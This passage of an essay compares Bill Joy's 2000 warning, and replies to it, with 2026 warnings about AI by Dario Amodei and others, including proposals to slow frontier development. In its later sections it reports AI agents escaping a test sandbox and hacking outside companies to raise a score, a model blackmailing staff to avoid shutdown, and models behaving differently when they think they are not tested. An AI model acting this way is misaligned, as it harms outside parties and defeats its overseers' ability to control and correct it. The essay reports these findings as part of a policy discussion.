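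But some of Joy's language, taken alone, describes technology as autonomous. He writes that people are entering the century "with no plan, no control, no brakes". He says twice that a process can take on "a life of its own", and he quotes Thoreau's complaint that the railroad "rides upon us".

However, Joy blames this momentum on "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know". His longest example is the atomic bomb, which physicists kept building after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for it. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that the bomb was dropped because nobody had "the courage or the foresight to say no". A process that continues because people fail to object is under human control, even if they control it badly. Joy says explicitly that he doesn't think it is too late to change course, and he would have little reason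 to plan inspections if he thought technology was unstoppable.

The closing pages of Joy's essay fit neo-Luddism best. Joy doubts that perpetual economic growth makes people happy, says there is a limit to material needs, and quotes Thoreau again on the wealth of those who can let things alone. Jones's neo-Luddites, who practice voluntary simplicity, would agree with all of it. But these pages describe a mood and a way of living, and the treaties would be just as necessary in a consumerist society. Joy's remedy is therefore mostly not neo-Luddite by Jones's own definition, though his tone often is.

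### Three replies to Joy

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) quoted Kaczynski's paragraph as the words of "one observer" and then revealed who the observer was, as he had done in his book. He agreed with Kaczynski about how deeply the benefits and risks of technology are entangled but disagreed about which are greater.

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and often defended him against people who thought the technologies he feared were impossible, but he objected to how much Joy wanted to give up. He thought it untenable to give up all technology, as Kaczynski proposed, or even a single field such as nanotechnology, which results from a trend toward smaller devices throughout engineering. He argued that a ban would deny treatments to the sick and drive the research underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on it.

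Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute, under which engineers would not build physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had added a design in which each device must get its copying instructions from a secure central server and can't replicate without them. Kurzweil also wanted regulation, police surveillance and technical defenses. He was reassured by the record of computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks.

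Joy could accept nearly all of this. Kurzweil says that they differ only over "granularity", and Joy's essay already seems to call for a ban on free-living replicators. The best reply on Joy's behalf is that fine-grained relinquishment works least well against the nearest danger, which is biological. Kurzweil concedes that Merkle's server is impossible in ordinary biology, because living cells carry their own instructions, and he expects any college biotechnology laboratory to be able to make a deadly pathogen. The comparison with computer viruses doesn't help much either, because programmers usually write the fix after the first machines have been infected. Kurzweil answers that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, which is likely, but they would still have to respond in time.

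The philosopher Max More was much ruder. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He wrote it for the Extropy Institute, a think tank that looked forward to humans transcending their biological limits. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promise wealth, health and military power. Nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If only responsible countries held back, in his view, they would disarm themselves and leave the most dangerous tools to the most hateful people. More wanted open societies to speed up their research and concentrate on defenses.

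Max More compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite possible loss makes belief in God the prudent bet. Relinquishment is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of everything extinction would destroy, exceeds the value of the benefits forgone. The two men disagree about whether relinquishment would reduce that probability. More thinks that a global ban has almost no chance of happening and that a partial one would make disaster more likely. If he is right, the argument fails however much extinction would destroy. He adds that mere survival isn't the highest value, so he might reject relinquishment even if it worked.

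More's criticism is careless in places. He accuses Joy of giving the Foresight Institute no credit, although Joy describes its founding and purpose. His point about universal agreement is harder to answer, and Joy has no plan for a country that refuses. But Joy's favorite precedent partly answers the charge of disarmament. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, reasoning that its own discoveries would make it less safe once others copied them. Where attack is easier than defense and knowledge leaks, speeding up research in an open society can also arm its enemies. This argument supports giving up work on recipes for new pathogens but not work on vaccines, and much research contributes to both. More accepted some fine-grained, voluntary relinquishment where a safer path exists.

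Brown and Duguid made a different objection, the one closest to Jones's. They thought Joy had "tunnel vision" because he saw technology clearly but missed the society around it. They noted that enthusiasts in the 1950s predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and treaties slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops looked just as unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) quoted Joy's phrase "no brakes" and replied that governments, courts, professional networks and social movements are the brakes. They also pointed out that replicators depend on their surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and an artificial device would need a carefully controlled environment, which people could take away.

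Brown and Duguid were right about Joy's rhetoric, but less so about his remedy. Joy asks for treaties, inspectors and professional codes, which are all social institutions. Several of the successes they cite also involve products that need large sites or willing customers. A boycott that could ruin a seed company wouldn't stop someone making a pathogen in secret. Some of their reassurance is also out of date, because they thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and machines now converse fluently.

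Brown and Duguid credited Joy with something he hadn't claimed, a place in a tradition of "self-unfulfilling prophecies." Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outrun food, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid thought both men helped to prevent what they foretold, because people acted on their warnings. Their only complaint was that Joy, like Malthus and Wells, had thought too little about how to respond. In their longer reply they singled out the refusal of individual scientists to do dangerous work, which seemed to them weak compared with the threat. It would be weak on its own, but Joy wanted the scientists' oath to help inspectors enforce a treaty.

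## What the reading implies for later warnings about AI

Jones published *Against Technology* in 2006, so it doesn't discuss later warnings about AI. His subsequent books are about video games, the digital humanities, the early history of computing with texts, and cell towers, not whether AI is dangerous. Any implications for today's warnings are therefore inferred from his reading of Joy, and he might not accept them.

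Three questions from Jones's reading apply fairly easily to later warnings about AI. Is the warning persuasive because an insider changed their mind? Does its author take care to disown the Luddites? Is it about particular systems, or about technology as a single force? The answers can help readers judge how close a warning is to neo-Luddism, but not whether it is correct.

### Joy in Amodei's essay

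Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, owes the most to Joy. In his long essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he took the title of the section on terrorism, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy and quoted Joy's contrast between nuclear weapons and the newer technologies. In a footnote, he recalls reading Joy's essay when it came out and says that it had "a profound impact on me". He thinks it too pessimistic. Like Kurzweil, he understood Joy to be proposing the relinquishment of "whole areas of technology", which he rejects. But he calls the issues Joy raised "surprisingly prescient".

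Amodei restates Joy's argument in terms of motive and ability. Someone able to make a plague has probably spent years earning a doctorate and has a career to lose, so people with the ability seldom have the motive. He fears that an AI model could supply the missing ability by coaching an angry loner through the work over weeks or months. He cites Kaczynski as one of the rare people who had both. Joy had used Kaczynski in the same way when he called it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician.

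Amodei's version of the warning repairs a weakness in Joy's. Joy wrote that "knowledge alone" would be enough for mass destruction, a phrase Amodei leaves out when quoting him. Amodei points out that genomes are freely available but much of the practical know-how isn't. He argues that would-be attackers have lacked a patient expert to help when something goes wrong, and that AI could be that expert. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei also leaves out Joy's remark about self-replication but still relies on the idea. Biology worries him most because germs spread by themselves, while people have to organize vaccines and treatment.

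Joy's best-known warning after the Wired essay was also about biology. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote in the New York Times that publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus had been extremely foolish, because it amounted to the design of a weapon. Kurzweil could support relinquishing this one specific piece of knowledge, but it was already public. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order containing the 1918 flu sequence. He wants a law requiring such companies to screen their orders, which is roughly what can still be done once the knowledge is public.

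### Changes of heart

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which comes close to Joy's title. But the letter contained no conversion story, and several prominent signers had been worried for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came closer to a conversion story that May, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers and told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, which was further than Joy ever went.

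Amodei isn't a convert of that sort either, since he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, before he founded Anthropic (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But he did change his mind about the remedy. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", although he saw a path to "a slight moderation". By September he was writing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models.

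His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up work on the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an accident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet.

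Altman's word "viscerally" would fit Jones's account of an epiphany. But the agents' break-in at two companies is better evidence than a disturbing page in someone else's manuscript, because investigators can establish what the agents did and other laboratories can check their own systems for the same behavior. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Willison (2026) later put the number of signers at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced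 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In September, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, wrote that a consensus was forming in the industry and quoted Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

Joy's warning was news because he was a defector. More than a thousand employees who warn about AI while keeping their jobs and their employer's support are not defectors, so Jones's conversion story doesn't describe them. Their number makes it harder to dismiss the worry as one man's mood. But their companies might gain from the rules they request, which weakens the presumption that people who speak against their own trade must be sincere.

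David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, directly attacked the insiders' sincerity. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was "orchestrated". Coxon's resignation had set off the new emphasis on reform. If Sacks's suggestion were true, it would be a good reason to discount the resignation as testimony, but it would have no bearing on what OpenAI's agents did in July.

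### From "Luddite" to "doomer"

Critics of AI warnings have used the old insult "Luddite". In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was a Luddite but accused them of encouraging a neo-Luddite impulse. Jones had found people using the formula "I'm not a Luddite, but" when they warned about technology, and Atkinson made that disclaimer for Musk and Hawking while criticizing them.

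By 2026 the usual words for dismissing warnings about AI had changed. Amodei listed the accusations against Anthropic's warnings as "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". "Luddite" suggests someone who fears machines out of ignorance, so the word is hard to apply to Amodei, whose company builds them and had a record-breaking stock market debut in November.

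"Doomer" is now used much as "Luddite" was in 2000, and people who warn about AI disown the label in much the same way. In his January essay, Amodei put avoiding "doomerism" first among his rules for discussing risk. He meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI "in a quasi-religious way". He complained of earlier voices whose language was "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", both of which Jones heard in Joy.

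They are also easy to find in Amodei. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage", heads his section on disobedient AI with the computer's line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and closes by appealing to "our spirit and our soul". Jones might take the denial as a sign of anxiety. Amodei gives a more practical reason for it. Sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 led to a backlash, and he wanted to persuade policymakers who had stopped listening.

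### One force or particular systems

One passage in Amodei's January essay resembles the views Jones describes in his chapter on the internet boom. Amodei writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that such systems all but arise by themselves once someone brings together enough data and computing power. He thinks powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment people had transistors, or perhaps since they first controlled fire. Amodei builds AI himself, and here he describes it as an autonomous technology. He welcomes it, as the investors Jones describes did, and also dreads it, as the neo-Luddites did. He calls the belief in inevitable doom "self-fulfilling", as Lanier had said of the belief in autonomous technology, but he doesn't apply the objection to his own claim that AI was bound to arrive.

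Amodei's argument against stopping is more political than that passage suggests. He argues that other companies would build AI nearly as fast, authoritarian governments would keep going, and nobody has a way to make them stop. Joy also explained momentum as a result of competition between people. By November, Amodei was writing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Jones could agree with nearly all of that. In January, Amodei had also named AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, which he found "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

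The 2023 letter was specific from the start. It called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, not on AI development in general. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because laboratories would have had nothing useful to do with it. He compared studying the weak models of 2023 to learn about dangerous ones to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection to pausing for research, but the signers also wanted time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and Amodei asks for something similar now. Institutions take time to build, and as thezvi argued in defending the employees' statement, it will be too late to coordinate without groundwork in advance.

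Critics can be more specific now partly because the systems exist. Joy had to extrapolate from chip speeds to the robots of 2030. Amodei can report that in a laboratory experiment Claude, told that it was about to be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and that other companies' models often did the same. Such tests have limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized during some evaluations that it was being tested, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed it was not being tested. Skeptics can still rerun these experiments, which was not possible with Joy's gray goo scenario.

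### What Amodei would give up

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, summarizes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both release and internal training.
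- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the access of employees.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed certain thresholds of capability without matching gains in safety and security could not go into training or use.

Joy wanted people to give up knowledge, apparently for good, whereas Amodei mostly wants companies to wait. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and he still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". The thresholds come closest to relinquishment, since a company could never train or deploy a model that it failed to make safe enough. But each threshold would apply to a single product, whose maker could meet it, and Kurzweil would probably have called this fine-grained relinquishment.

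Joy and Amodei are closer on verification. Like Joy's inspectors, the outside evaluators would go into private companies. Amodei calls them "the key step for *verifiability*" and compares them to supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has already let some in. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a safety nonprofit, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Joy's inspectors would have been there to make findings like this about companies' internal work.

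Joy started from treaties, whereas Amodei leaves agreement with authoritarian governments until last and doubts how far it can go. In January, Amodei made an exception for biological weapons because of the treaties that Joy had also cited. Both men want rules that bind everyone, unlike Jones's neo-Luddites, who gave up technology in their own lives.

Anthropic's first steps are much smaller than the proposed law. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quoted Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and reported that over 100 staff were moving to safety work. The company's shares were up about 8 percent that morning,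 so investors don't seem to have taken the news as a renunciation.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of the AI industry to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the driver to stop. He had described Amodei as proposing to slow to about 50, but changed that figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

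Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from full self-improvement to a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, or somewhat less in practice because researchers could keep working with older models. In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, the longer waits in the law Amodei proposes might just provide an extra year, but the 14-day waits in his company's experiment would fall far short of it.

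### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. Joy never had to answer this charge, because Sun sold computers, and limits on engineered microbes would not have protected it from a competitor.

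The charge of regulatory capture has some force against Amodei. Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a wait that applied to everyone would make it harder for a rival to overtake the leader. But the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would bind Anthropic first. The California and New York laws that Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Jones thinks the important question is who controls a technology, so he would presumably also ask who controls its rules.

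In September, Sacks made a different objection, that laboratories that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission. Bolt (2026) repeated it approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic had partly answered it in June, when it argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown needs several laboratories, in several countries, able to check on one another (Quartz, 2026). Competitors who agree to slow down may also run into legal trouble, which is why Amodei wants government support. Still, Sacks has a point, because Anthropic could have adopted the 60-day wait on its own but chose 14 days. Its leaders evidently weren't willing to give up more of their lead without a law.

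It is uncertain how much support Amodei's proposals for regulating AI have. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote on December 1 that they had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". A day later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits.

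### Workers and AI

In January, Amodei also warned that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He wants companies to find new work for their employees where they can, and governments to tax those who benefit. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". The Luddites bargained as such a mob, but in Amodei's essay employers and the government make most of the decisions.

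In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites, the journalist Brian Merchant argues that they fought factory owners' use of machines to cut wages and devalue work, and that people whose employers now manage or replace them with software are in a similar position. He uses "Luddite" as a compliment. In 2025 his newsletter began publishing workers' accounts of losing their jobs to AI. He writes about a dispute between employers and employees that is already under way, so he is much closer to the historical Luddites Jones describes than Joy or Amodei is.

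He also complicates Jones's contrast between the two groups. Jones could say that the neo-Luddites of the 1990s were fighting over culture because their livelihoods were fairly safe. AI directly threatens the livelihoods of knowledge workers. When Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023, limits on AI were among their demands. Under the contract they won, a studio can't require a writer to use AI and must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. Like the croppers of Yorkshire, who lost their fight, the screenwriters were bargaining over pay and control in their own trade.
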